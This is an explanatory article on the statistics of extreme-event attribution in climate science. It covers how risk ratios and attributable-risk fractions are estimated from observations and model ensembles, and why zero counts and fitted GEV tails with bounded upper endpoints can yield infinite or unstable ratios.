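# Estimating tail probabilities and unbounded risk ratios in extreme-event attribution

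## How event attribution turns a weather extreme into a ratio of probabilities

Extreme event attribution is a field of climate science, dating from the early 2000s, that estimates how much human-caused climate change altered the likelihood or intensity of a particular heatwave, flood, drought or storm. The public usually hears its results as a statement that climate change made an event some number of times more likely, with a range of uncertainty. Many of the figures in the news come from World Weather Attribution, an international collaboration of scientists that has produced rapid studies since 2015, often within weeks of an event. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), a US review of the field, places the highest confidence in findings on extreme heat and cold, and the lowest in findings on thunderstorms, tornadoes and other events that depend on processes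 too small for global climate models to represent well.

### Two climates, two probabilities

After a disaster, people ask whether climate change caused it. Stott, Stone and Allen (2004), in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, called this an "ill-posed question" if "caused" is meant deterministically, because almost any such event could have happened by chance in an unaltered climate. Van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues (2021), in *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution*, compare this to smoking and lung cancer. Although no one can show that a particular smoker would not have developed cancer anyway, researchers with enough records can compare how often smokers and non-smokers develop it.

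Attribution makes the same comparison between two climates. The factual climate is the climate as it is. The counterfactual climate is the climate as it would be without human-caused warming, with volcanoes still erupting and the sun still varying as they did. Write p1 for the yearly probability of the event in the factual climate and p0 for its yearly probability in the counterfactual climate. Two measures follow:

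risk ratio = p1 / p0

fraction of attributable risk (FAR) = 1 − p0 / p1

The return period is 1 divided by the yearly probability of an event at least as extreme as the one in question.

Suppose that a summer as hot as the last one has p1 = 1 in 50 and p0 = 1 in 200. The return periods are 50 years and 200 years, the risk ratio is 4, and the FAR is 1 − 50/200 = 0.75. Over 200 years, the factual climate produces four such summers on average and the counterfactual climate produces one. The FAR is the fraction of the four that are extra, which is three quarters. It does not mean that warming caused three quarters of the heat. A 50-year return period also does not guarantee such a summer every 50 years. If the years are independent, a 50-year stretch of the factual climate has only about a 64% chance of containing at least one.

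Many studies call the risk ratio, p1/p0, the probability ratio. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020) document the World Weather Attribution method in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*. They prefer "probability ratio" because they use "risk" for the whole impact of an event, including how exposed and vulnerable people are.

The risk ratio and the FAR carry the same information on different scales. Paciorek, Stone and Wehner (2018), in *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather*, work with the ratio, partly because its logarithm is symmetric for increases and decreases. A fourfold rise and a fourfold fall in probability are equally far from zero on the log scale, but their FARs are 0.75 and −3. The FAR also cannot exceed 1, so a tenfold difference between two very large risk ratios barely changes it.

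### Where the measures came from

The idea began when Allen (2003), in *Liability for climate change*, asked whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate, and proposed borrowing concepts from epidemiology and environmental law. Epidemiologists could already describe causes that raise a risk without guaranteeing an outcome. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate-science panel, credits the climate version of the FAR formula to Allen's article.

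A year later Stott and colleagues applied it to the European summer of 2003. They used the mean summer temperature over a large part of continental Europe and the Mediterranean, with a threshold of 1.6 °C above the 1961–1990 average. Only 2003 had exceeded that threshold since the record began in 1851. Their best estimate of the FAR was 0.75, a fourfold increase in risk, as in the example above. But this first study of its kind led with a more cautious lower limit and left the best estimate to the body of the paper. The lower limit was that human influence had very likely (with more than 90% confidence) at least doubled the risk. In 2005 Stone and Allen formally defined the FAR and the risk ratio, and Paciorek and colleagues note that little formal statistical work on the method followed for more than a decade.

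The analogy with epidemiology is imperfect because epidemiologists can observe thousands of patients, some exposed to a hazard and some not, while there is only one Earth, and all of it is exposed. In a law review article, *Scientific Challenges in the Attribution of Harm to Human Influence on Climate*, Allen, Pall and colleagues (2007) listed as an open question whether a measure designed for populations can describe an unprecedented change in a single system. They also pointed out how easily the language misleads. All of them would have signed both the statement that human influence played a substantial role in causing the 2003 heatwave and the statement that nobody can attribute a single weather event to human influence. The two statements are consistent only if "causing" means "contributing to the risk of".

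### The event sets the threshold

The probability of one particular heatwave in all its detail is close to zero in any climate. Attribution studies therefore estimate the probability of any event at least as extreme as the observed one. They measure severity with a single number, such as the temperature at one station or the rainfall over a river basin. The observed event's value becomes the threshold, and p1 and p0 are the probabilities of reaching or exceeding it.

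For heat, the number is often the highest daily temperature of each year, so sixty years of daily readings give sixty values. In Europe, where long heatwaves do more harm than single hot afternoons, researchers may use the highest three-day average instead.

These choices change the result, sometimes by a lot. Averaging over a large area or a long period smooths out much of the natural variability but leaves the warming trend nearly intact, which raises the risk ratio. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues note that the Europe-wide average for June to August 2003 gives higher ratios than the hottest ten days in a few places, although those ten days did the most damage. Return periods also depend on how the event is defined. For the three-day rainfall that Hurricane Harvey brought to Houston in 2017, the return period was more than 9,000 years at a single station, but roughly 800 years for a similar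 downpour anywhere on the US Gulf Coast. Because a risk ratio applies to only one definition of an event, two studies of the same heatwave can report different ratios and both be correct.

### Evidence from the observed record

Researchers estimate the two probabilities from two kinds of evidence, one of which is the weather record. The Royal Statistical Society's 2025 explainer, *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends*, gives an example from Heathrow airport in London, with a threshold of 35 °C. The yearly maximum temperature passed the threshold in 1 of the 32 years from 1960 to 1991 and in 6 of the 33 years from 1992 to 2024. These frequencies are about 3% and 18%, and their ratio is nearly 6.

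That ratio depends on a single hot year in the earlier period. With one more such year it would have been about 3, and with none its denominator would have been zero. Counting makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it records only whether each year passed the threshold.

Regression uses the values of all 65 yearly maxima, although only seven passed the threshold. The statistician plots each year's maximum against that year's global mean temperature and fits a line. At Heathrow the yearly maximum rises by about 5 °C for each 1 °C of global warming. The statistician then describes the scatter of single years around the line with an extreme value distribution, usually the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, a family of curves for the largest value in each year. The line and the scatter together give the probability of passing 35 °C at any level of warming. The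 society estimates this probability at 4.5% for 1975 and 41.5% for 2025, which correspond to return periods of about 22 years and a little over two years. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 9. This is larger than the ratio from counting, at least partly because it compares two single years rather than two three-decade averages. Unlike counting, this method depends on the fitted curve being right.

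Human activity had already warmed the climate somewhat by 1975, so neither Heathrow figure is a full comparison with the counterfactual climate. Philip and colleagues regress on a smoothed series of global mean temperature and may use the late nineteenth century to represent a world without human emissions. The method assumes that global warming is the main thing that changed. This assumption fails in some places, such as India, where air pollution and irrigation affect heat as much as global warming does. The method also needs long records, ideally 150 years of consistent measurements, which hardly any place has because stations move and instruments change.

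### Evidence from climate models

No one can observe the counterfactual climate, so the second source of evidence is a pair of simulated climates, one with human influence and one without. Researchers simulate each with an ensemble, which is a large number of runs of a climate model. In the simplest case, the runs within an ensemble differ only in their starting conditions. The atmosphere is chaotic, so slightly different starts soon lead to different weather, and each run supplies another sample of what that climate could have produced.

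*Quantifying the effect of interannual ocean variability on the attribution of extreme climate events* (Risser, Stone and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical pair of climate model ensembles. The factual ensemble used observed greenhouse gases, aerosols, land use, solar output and ocean surface temperatures. For the counterfactual ensemble, the modellers set the human contribution to atmospheric chemistry back to its 1855 level, cooled the ocean surface by the warming they attribute to people, and adjusted the sea ice to match. Each ensemble had 50 runs for 1982 to 1996, 100 for 1997 to 2010, and 400 for 2011 to 2013.

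The simplest estimate of an event's probability is the share of runs in which it occurs. If it occurs in 8 of 400 factual runs and 2 of 400 counterfactual runs, the estimates are 1 in 50 and 1 in 200.

Model runs take computing time, and in 2004 Stott and colleagues, like others doing early studies, had too few to count very hot summers directly. They instead inferred how common such summers were from the average summer temperature, assuming a fixed link between the two. An exceptionally large ensemble let Pall and colleagues drop that assumption in 2011, but their model simulated only part of the climate system. Modellers usually save computing time by leaving out the ocean and prescribing its surface temperature, because a model that simulates the ocean can need decades or centuries of simulated time to settle down. The results may then hold only for the ocean conditions of the chosen year,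 for example a year with El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

More model runs reduce only sampling error. With an infinite ensemble that error would vanish, as Paciorek and colleagues point out. p0 would then be exactly right for the model's climate, but it could still be wrong for the Earth's.

An observed trend includes the effects of everything that changed over the period, while a pair of model ensembles can isolate human influence. World Weather Attribution uses both, and checks the models against the observations before combining the results.

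### The problem with the denominator

In June 2026 a heatwave broke records across western Europe. World Weather Attribution found the heat 200 times more likely than it would have been in the climate of 2003 (St. John, *Europe's extreme heat would be impossible without climate change, scientists say*, Associated Press, 2026). For night-time temperatures, *Europe’s heatwave ‘virtually impossible’ without climate change, scientists say* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives a factor of 100. For the climate of 1976, the reported finding is "virtually impossible" rather than a ratio. The study's lead author, Theodore Keeping, said his team would have expected never to see the event in that climate. The team still estimated the change in intensity, finding that a comparable heatwave in June 1976 would have been about 3.5 °C cooler by day.

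The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave had raised the same difficulty, and continued warming is likely to make such cases more common. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* analysed 213 heatwaves and found that climate change had made every one more likely, and that this effect is accelerating.

The arithmetic is easy to follow if p1 stays at 1 in 50 while p0 shrinks:

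| p0 | Risk ratio | FAR | Average number of events in 400 counterfactual runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 4 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 40 | 0.975 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 400 | 0.9975 | 0.02 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 | 0 |

In the last three rows, neither 400 runs nor 150 years of observations will most likely contain an event, so the data provide little basis for distinguishing a ratio of 40 from one of 400 or infinity. A risk ratio has no upper limit, and its size depends most on the quantity we know least about. This problem is also worst for the events that matter most, because societies adapt to the extremes they experience often and tend to suffer most from those that were once too rare to prepare for.

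## Counting events in simulations when the counterfactual count is zero

The simplest way to estimate p1 and p0 from a pair of ensembles is to divide the number of runs in which the event occurs by the total number of runs in each ensemble, but this works poorly for rare events. If the event occurs only in factual runs, the estimate of p0 is zero and the estimated ratio is infinite. If it occurs in neither ensemble, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. A count of zero doesn't mean that the event is impossible. As Paciorek and colleagues point out, researchers may have good reasons to think that it could happen, but too few runs to see it.

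Counterfactual ensembles often contain no events even when the true risk ratio is modest. If an event occurs in 5% of factual runs and the true ratio is 8, the counterfactual probability p0 is 0.625%. An ensemble of 100 counterfactual runs will then contain no events about 53% of the time, and studies with this design would report an infinite ratio in those cases.

### What zero hits can rule out

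Zero hits still put a limit on how large p0 can be. If each run has probability p0 of producing the event, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p0)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest p0 that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p0)^n = 0.05, so p0 ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because ln(0.05) is nearly −3 and ln(1 − p0) is close to −p0 when p0 is small. For 400 runs the limit is 3/400, or about 1 in 133.

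Doctors use the same formula and call it the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero for new keyhole operations. A surgeon who has operated on 300 patients without cutting a bile duct can rule out only risks above 1%. Drug regulators also use the rule for side effects not seen in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can give an unobserved side effect a higher official frequency than it really has. A small trial gives a high limit of 3/n, where n is the number of patients, however rare the side effect is.

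A Bayesian statistician instead starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of p0 is before seeing the runs, and updates it with the count. The usual priors keep the estimate above zero, but when there are no hits, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. After 400 runs without a hit, a prior that treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives an average p0 of about 1 in 400. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when one claims no prior knowledge, gives about 1 in 800. If p1 is 1 in 50, the ratio is 8 with the first prior and 16 with the second.

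*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about this kind of conflict and recommends priors that use whatever else is known about the event. It also warns that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when someone uses it as a best estimate in a later calculation or decision.

### Why resampling does not help

Attribution researchers have often used the bootstrap to measure sampling uncertainty. They draw runs at random from the original ensemble, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the old one. Doing this for both ensembles gives a new risk ratio. After several hundred repetitions, the spread of these ratios shows roughly how much the estimate would vary from one pair of ensembles to another.

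If none of the 400 counterfactual runs produces the event, however, no resampled set contains it either, so every resampled ratio is infinite and their spread contains no information about how large p0 might be.

The problem remains even when the counterfactual simulations produce a few hits. With a single hit, about 37% of the resampled sets will omit it and give an infinite ratio. With two hits the figure is about 14%, and with three about 5%. The standard deviation of the ratios is undefined if any of them is infinite. Some researchers discard the infinite values, but Paciorek and colleagues find no clear justification for this, and it removes the largest ratios.

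Fitting a distribution to the tail does not always avoid the difficulty either. Jeon, Paciorek and Wehner (2016), in *Quantile-based Bias Correction and Uncertainty Quantification of Extreme Event Attribution Statements*, estimated a finite risk ratio of about 2.1 million for the central US heatwave of 2011. When they resampled the data 500 times, 246 of the ratios were infinite. They calculated an interval from the remaining 254 but advised readers not to rely on it.

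Paciorek and colleagues also object to how some studies interpret the bootstrap even when it works. The resampled ratios show how the estimate scatters around the true ratio, but researchers have sometimes treated them as a distribution of the true ratio itself. This matters when the scatter is skewed. If some resampled ratios fall far above the original estimate, the procedure is prone to overshooting, so the true ratio may be well below the estimate. Someone who treats the resampled ratios as plausible true values will instead conclude that the true ratio may be well above it.

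### A lower bound from the factual hits

Hansen, Auffhammer and Solow (2014), in *On the Attribution of a Single Event to Climate Change*, derived a one-sided interval for the FAR that works when the counterfactual count is zero. The same argument gives a lower confidence bound on the risk ratio. Suppose the two ensembles have equal numbers of runs, and the event occurs in k factual runs and in no counterfactual runs.

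1. Let r be the true risk ratio. On average, the factual runs produce r hits for every hit in the counterfactual runs.
2. Any given hit therefore has probability q = r/(r + 1) of coming from a factual run.
3. If the hits are independent, the probability that all k of them come from factual runs is q^k.
4. The smaller r is, the less likely this becomes. Solving q^k = 0.05 finds the point at which it would happen only 5% of the time, which is q = 0.05^(1/k).
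5. Rearranging step 2 turns q back into a ratio: r = q/(1 − q).

With k = 10, q is 0.741 and the bound is 0.741/0.259, or 2.9. With k = 100, q is 0.970 and the bound is 33.

Statisticians call this procedure inverting a test. A test checks whether the data would be too surprising if the ratio had a particular value, such as 1. To invert the test, the statistician repeats it for every possible value and keeps the values that pass. Those values make up the confidence interval, and the smallest of them is the lower confidence bound. When the counterfactual count is zero, the interval has no upper end because no ratio is too large to fit the data.

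| Factual hits (k) | q | Lower bound on the risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.473 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.549 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.741 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.970 | 33 |

For ten or more hits, the bound is about k/3 (k/3 minus a half is closer). The rule of three also gives k/3, by dividing the estimated p1 of k/n by the largest plausible p0 of 3/n. But it treats the estimate of p1 as exact, so its bound is too high when there are few hits. With two hits, it gives 0.67 instead of 0.29.

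The event must occur at least five times in the factual simulations for the lower bound to exceed 1, the value that means warming had no effect. With four or fewer occurrences, this method cannot establish that the event has become more likely, even though the estimated ratio is infinite. Hansen and colleagues called their intervals surprisingly wide for this reason.

The bound depends on the number of factual hits, not on how close to impossible the event is in the counterfactual climate. An event with a p0 of 1 in 10,000 will usually be absent from 400 counterfactual runs, just like an event that could never happen without warming. If each produces 20 factual hits, the bound is about 6 for both. Even an event that occurs in all 400 factual runs cannot have a bound much above 130 without more runs.

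When the ensembles differ in size, the bound is multiplied by the number of counterfactual runs divided by the number of factual runs. Hansen and colleagues also meant the method for historical records, where the periods before and after a change in climate usually differ in length. For records, they added the condition that the researcher must not choose the event because it was rare in the earlier period. An event chosen because it had never happened before will always have an earlier count of zero, so that zero is not evidence of change.

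Intervals can also be wide when counts are well above zero. Hansen and colleagues compared 39 intense North Atlantic hurricanes in the 30 years from 1950 to 1979 with 53 in the next 33 years. The ratio of the yearly rates is about 1.2, with a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 1.8, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest decline to a near doubling.

### An illustration with the 2021 heatwave

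The Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021 shows how many simulated years counting requires. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, treated it as a 1-in-1,000-year event in the factual climate. One of their climate models, CAM5.1, supplied 4,090 factual years from 99 simulations and 3,823 counterfactual years from 89. They did not estimate the ratio by counting, so what follows only illustrates what counting would have given.

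A 1-in-1,000-year event should occur about four times in 4,090 factual years. If it occurs exactly four times in those years and never in the 3,823 counterfactual years, the estimated risk ratio is infinite. The lower bound on the ratio is 0.90 × 3,823/4,090, or about 0.84, which does not exclude a ratio of 1 (no effect). If warming had no effect, all four events would still fall in the factual years about 7% of the time.

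A fifth hit would raise the bound to 1.1, but when the average is four hits, five or more occur by chance only about 39% of the time. So even if the heatwave were impossible without warming, nearly 8,000 simulated years would more often than not fail to show that warming had made it more likely. A bound of 10 would require about 32 factual hits and no counterfactual ones, which means roughly 32,000 simulated years of each climate.

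Philip and colleagues instead fitted an extreme value distribution to the yearly maxima from the same model and got a risk ratio of 240, with a 95% interval from 150 to 380. This differs greatly from 0.84 because they used every year's temperature, including those below the threshold, and assumed that the fitted curve is right far out in the tail.

### Testing the interval methods

Hansen and colleagues' bound is one of several that work with a count of zero. Paciorek and colleagues compared ten interval methods on artificial data with known risk ratios. They combined four ensemble sizes (25, 50, 100 and 400 runs), five risk ratios (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) and five factual probabilities (from 1% to 20%) into 100 scenarios. For each scenario, they generated 5,000 pairs of ensembles and applied every method to each pair.

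Their main criterion was coverage, which is how often a method's intervals contain the true value over repeated use. A 95% lower bound should fall at or below the true ratio in 95% of datasets. The method is overconfident if this happens less often, and if it happens more often, the researcher reports a lower bound than the data support.

Five of the ten methods were versions of the bootstrap. A sixth assumed that the logarithm of the estimated ratio follows a normal distribution, and it also breaks down when a count is zero. The other four invert a test or do something close to it:

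- The Wilson method, which Hansen and colleagues use when the counterfactual count is above zero, looks only at how the hits divide between the two ensembles and applies an approximate interval that Wilson published in 1927.
- The Koopman method inverts Pearson's chi-square test, which measures how far the observed counts lie from the counts one would expect under a given ratio.
- The likelihood-ratio method finds the probabilities that fit the data best, first with no restriction and then with the ratio fixed at a given value. It rejects the value if fixing it makes the fit much worse.
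- The Wang-Shan method ranks every possible pair of counts by how strongly it points to a large ratio, then calculates the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one. The answer depends on p1, which is unknown, so the method uses the p1 that makes the bound lowest.

Paciorek and colleagues focused on ensembles of 100 runs. The lower bounds from the likelihood-ratio method and two of the bootstrap methods had coverage below 95%. The Wilson, Koopman and Wang-Shan lower bounds were too conservative, with coverage above 95%, for most of the risk ratios tested. For upper bounds, Wang-Shan was also conservative, Koopman and the likelihood-ratio method had coverage somewhat below 95%, and Wilson's coverage was sometimes far below 95%. With 400 runs, coverage was generally closer to 95%.

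The bootstrap did worst overall. One version uses the standard deviation of the resampled ratios, and the researchers left it out of their figures because some of those ratios were zero, infinite or undefined in almost every scenario. The other versions often gave no lower bound, especially when the true ratio was large and the event rare, which is when researchers most need one. Their coverage scores are also somewhat overstated, because the calculation excluded every dataset for which a method failed. The four test-based methods failed only when the event occurred in neither ensemble.

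For counted data, Paciorek and colleagues recommend the Koopman or Wang-Shan method, and prefer Wang-Shan when the ensemble is small and the upper bound matters too. Wang-Shan takes a lot of computing, but researchers can store the results in a lookup table. Paciorek and colleagues consider the likelihood-ratio method an option for those who find the other two too conservative, if they keep in mind that its intervals can be too short. Importantly, it also works with fitted tails.

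### Texas in 2011

Paciorek and colleagues then applied the Koopman and likelihood-ratio methods to the Texas summer of 2011, the state's hottest and driest in more than a century of records. They used 400 factual and 400 counterfactual runs of CAM5.1, and averaged temperature over the whole state from March to August. The observed average was 2.62 °C above normal. They repeated the analysis for milder thresholds, with 90% intervals whose lower ends are 95% lower bounds:

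| Threshold (°C above normal) | Factual hits | Counterfactual hits | Risk ratio | Koopman interval | Likelihood-ratio interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.62 (observed) | 2 | 0 | infinite | 0.74 to infinity | 1.04 to infinity |
| 2.0 | 43 | 0 | infinite | 16 to infinity | 31 to infinity |
| 1.5 | 129 | 3 | 43 | 17 to 108 | 19 to 133 |
| 1.03 | 245 | 11 | 22 | 14 to 36 | 14 to 38 |
| 0.73 | 314 | 40 | 7.9 | 6.1 to 10.1 | 6.2 to 10.2 |
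| 0.43 | 357 | 90 | 4.0 | 3.4 to 4.6 | 3.4 to 4.7 |

The first two rows have the same estimated ratio, infinity, but very different lower bounds. Raising the threshold from 2.0 °C to 2.62 °C cuts the Koopman bound from 16 to 0.74 because the number of factual hits falls from 43 to 2. The lower bound does not imply that human influence on the hotter event is weaker. At the bottom of the table, the ratio is smaller because mild events are common in both climates and p1 cannot exceed 1.

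The table also shows that when hits are few, the choice of method can decide whether a study reports that climate change had any effect. For the observed event, the likelihood-ratio bound of 1.04 just excludes "no effect". Yet if warming had no effect, two hits would both fall in the factual ensemble one time in four, so they are weak evidence for a claim at 95% confidence. The method relies on an approximation that is accurate only for large samples, and here it makes the bound too high. Hansen and colleagues' formula gives a bound of 0.29 for the same counts, and 14 for the 43 hits in the second row. In the heatwave illustration, where that formula gave 0.84, the Koopman bound would be about 1.4 and the likelihood-ratio bound about 2.3.

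Paciorek and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of thresholds. In Texas, every threshold from 1.03 °C to 2.0 °C gives a lower bound of at least 14, which supports a claim much better than the two events at 2.62 °C do. The claim is still about the model's climate. Observations show little long-term summer warming in Texas, while the simulations show a large effect, and methods for handling sampling error cannot resolve this discrepancy.

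The drought was harder to analyse than the heat. Texas received 40% of its normal rainfall from March to August, and none of the 800 runs was that dry. Because neither ensemble contained such a drought, the risk ratio was undefined and counting could not give a bound. Paciorek and colleagues had to analyse less severe droughts instead, for which their best estimate of the risk ratio was about 2.

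## Fitting the tail, and how the ratio becomes infinite

Counting gave no result for the Texas drought because none of the 800 runs was dry enough. But the runs' rainfall totals still show how quickly summers become rarer as they get drier. Fitting a distribution to these totals, as in the Heathrow example, can give a probability even for an event more extreme than any in the data.

One option is to assume that the values follow a normal distribution, estimate its mean and variance, and calculate the probability of exceeding the threshold. As Paciorek and colleagues explain, this estimate is less noisy than a count if the assumption holds, and it can never be exactly zero because a normal distribution has no upper limit. But ordinary values near the middle largely determine the fit, and they may be a poor guide to the tail. Extreme value methods fit only the largest values, using a family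 of distributions that is mathematically justified for extremes. According to Li and Castro-Camilo (2025), in *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution*, fitted distributions generally perform better than counts when the estimated probabilities are small, and extreme value theory can assess events more extreme than any yet observed.

### What extreme value theory promises

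Averages of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution, whatever distribution the values came from. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) starts from a similar rule for maxima, the extremal types theorem. Suppose one repeatedly draws n independent values from the same distribution and keeps the largest each time. If the distribution of these maxima, suitably rescaled, converges as n grows, its limit must be a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution. A researcher can therefore use a GEV distribution to model the hottest day of each year without knowing the distribution of daily temperatures.

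The GEV distribution has three parameters: location (μ), scale (σ) and shape (ξ). The probability that a year's maximum exceeds a threshold x is

p = 1 − exp(−t), where t = [1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

When ξ is zero, t becomes exp(−(x − μ)/σ). For rare events t is small, and p is almost equal to t.

The location sets where the distribution lies on the temperature scale. It is not the average: the yearly maximum exceeds it in about 63% of years. The scale sets how widely the maxima spread, and the shape sets how the tail behaves:

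- With a negative shape, the tail is bounded. The probability reaches zero at an upper endpoint, μ − σ/ξ, and stays there.
- With a shape of zero, the tail is exponential. Far out, each extra degree divides the probability by the same factor, and there is no endpoint.
- With a positive shape, the tail is heavy. The probability falls more and more slowly in relative terms, so very large values remain possible.

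Jeon and colleagues note that fits to temperature usually give a negative shape parameter, while fits to rainfall usually give one of zero or above. Infinite risk ratios are therefore mostly a problem for heat.

Some researchers treat the upper endpoint as a physical limit. *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026), a study of mainland France, uses it as the worst case that equipment might face. In one example, the endpoint rises from around 44 °C in the past century to around 52 °C by the end of this century. Because a place's endpoint changes with its climate, an event can be possible now but impossible in the fitted counterfactual.

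The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, but a year has only 365 days. Neighbouring days also tend to have similar weather, and most days have no chance of being the hottest of the year. Paciorek and colleagues see a more serious problem with climate model ensembles. If the event is a hot season, each run supplies one value, so an ensemble has perhaps 50, 100 or 400 values, few of them in the tail. An event can also be extreme in the counterfactual climate but ordinary in the factual one, in which case the theory may not apply to the factual fit. For these reasons they often prefer counting, even though the counts can be zero.

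In *Combining large model ensembles with extreme value statistics to improve attribution statements*, Sippel, Mitchell and colleagues (2015) tested fitted tails against an ensemble large enough to show the tail directly. Volunteers' home computers had run 13,260 simulations of the European winter of 2013/14 in the factual climate and 22,129 in the counterfactual climate. The researchers took the coldest and the wettest day of each simulated winter, fitted GEV distributions to samples of 1,000 winters, and compared the results with the full ensemble.

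For events rarer than about 1 in 100 years, the fits could be quite inaccurate. They underestimated the heaviest rainfall in north-west Russia, and they were biased for extreme cold too. A standard goodness-of-fit test would not have revealed the rainfall problem, since 99% of the factual fits across that region passed it.

The fits improved when the researchers grouped the winters into blocks of ten and kept only the most extreme value from each block. Larger blocks bring the data closer to the conditions of the theorem, but they leave fewer values to fit, which increases the sampling error. Sippel and colleagues suggest using a large ensemble to find a block size that works, then relying on fits to smaller ensembles. For a 1-in-1,000-year event, fits to about 1,000 simulated winters gave results consistent with counting events in all 13,260. A 60-year weather station record is too short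 for ten-year blocks, which would leave only six values to fit.

### How warming enters the fit

Researchers get two probabilities from one fitted distribution by letting its parameters depend on global mean temperature. *Evidence synthesis in probabilistic extreme event attribution* (Haufs, Bücher and Schröter, 2026) describes the two usual ways of doing this.

The shift model is the usual choice for heat. The location changes in proportion to global temperature, while the scale and shape stay fixed:

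location = μ + α × (global temperature anomaly)

Here α is the number of degrees the local extreme rises per degree of global warming, about 5 at Heathrow. The fit estimates α together with the other three parameters. The factual curve is identical to the counterfactual curve except that it lies further to the right.

The scale model, which is common for rain, assumes that warming multiplies the location and the scale by the same factor, so all rainfall amounts grow by the same percentage. This assumption is based on the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, the physical law by which warmer air can hold more water vapour.

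The shift model is a simplification, and the evidence for it is mixed. Sippel and colleagues found that extreme winter cold had changed almost entirely through a shift in location, with no significant change in scale or shape. For extreme heat, Robin and Ribes (2020) fitted GEV distributions to an ensemble of climate models, and their tests suggested that the scale changes too. *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* (2026) estimates that in one region the location rises with global temperature while the scale appears to shrink.

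The estimate of α can also be misleading. Sherman, Huybers and Tziperman (2023), in *On the attribution of weather events to climate change*, applied the method to a simulation of the pre-industrial climate, in which greenhouse gases never changed, and still found a strong dependence on global temperature, for example in Australian heat extremes. El Niño and similar natural variations can affect local extremes a great deal while changing the global mean only a little, so a fit may give a large α unrelated to human influence. Their criticism applies only to the fit to observations, not to the evidence from climate models.

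### What the ratio does far out in the tail

Suppose that the location is 30 °C now and would be 28 °C without warming, and that the scale is 1.7 °C in both climates. Under the shift model, today's curve is the counterfactual curve moved 2 °C to the right, so the probability of passing 36 °C today is the same as the probability of passing 34 °C without warming. The risk ratio at 36 °C is therefore the factor by which the counterfactual probability falls as the threshold rises from 34 °C to 36 °C, which depends on the shape parameter.

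With a shape of −0.2, the upper endpoints are 30 + 1.7/0.2 = 38.5 °C now and 36.5 °C without warming. Replacing p by t, which is accurate for rare events, and rearranging gives

risk ratio ≈ [(38.5 − x) / (36.5 − x)]^5

The two differences are the distances from the threshold x to each endpoint, and the exponent 5 is 1/0.2. At 36 °C the distances are 2.5 and 0.5, so the ratio is (2.5/0.5)^5, or 3,125. As x approaches 36.5 °C, the denominator approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit.

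With a shape of zero, the threshold cancels out:

risk ratio ≈ exp(−(x − 30)/1.7) / exp(−(x − 28)/1.7) = exp(2/1.7) = 3.24

In general the limit is exp(shift/scale), and raising the threshold further makes no difference.

With a shape of +0.2, the distribution has lower endpoints instead, at 21.5 °C now and 19.5 °C without warming, and

risk ratio ≈ [(x − 19.5) / (x − 21.5)]^5

As x grows, a fixed gap of 2 °C matters less and less, so the ratio falls towards 1.

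The full GEV formula gives these values:

| Threshold (°C) | Ratio, shape −0.2 | Ratio, shape 0 | Ratio, shape +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 34 | 18.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 36 | 3,100 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 36.4 | 4 million | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 36.5 | infinite | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 38 | infinite | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 40 | undefined (0/0) | 3.2 | 1.7 |

The table uses the same 2 °C shift throughout, so an event of any given rarity is always 2 °C hotter than it would have been without warming. A ratio of 4 million is therefore not evidence of a stronger human influence than a ratio of 18.5.

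In the three columns, a threshold of 36 °C has a return period today of about 455 years with the negative shape, 35 years with the zero shape and 15 years with the positive shape. The ratios differ more when the events compared are equally rare. For an event with a return period of 455 years today, the ratios are about 3,100, 3.2 and 1.4.

With the negative shape, the ratio is infinite from the counterfactual endpoint (36.5 °C) to the factual one (38.5 °C), a band as wide as the shift. Above 38.5 °C the event is impossible in both fitted climates, so the ratio is undefined. Only very rare events fall in the infinite band here, because 36.5 °C has a return period of nearly 1,400 years today. But if warming had shifted the location by 4 °C instead of 2 °C, the counterfactual endpoint would be 34.5 °C, which has a return period of only about 44 years today. As the climate warms, infinite ratios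 will apply to events that are no longer especially unusual. Haufs and colleagues report that infinite estimates already occur frequently with World Weather Attribution's current method.

Near the endpoint, small errors in the inputs also change the ratio greatly. If the true shift were 1.5 °C rather than 2 °C, the ratio at 36 °C would be about 98 rather than 3,100. If the shift were 2 °C but warming had also reduced the scale from 1.7 to 1.6 °C, the ratio would be about 1,400. With a shape of zero, the smaller shift would reduce the ratio only from 3.2 to 2.4.

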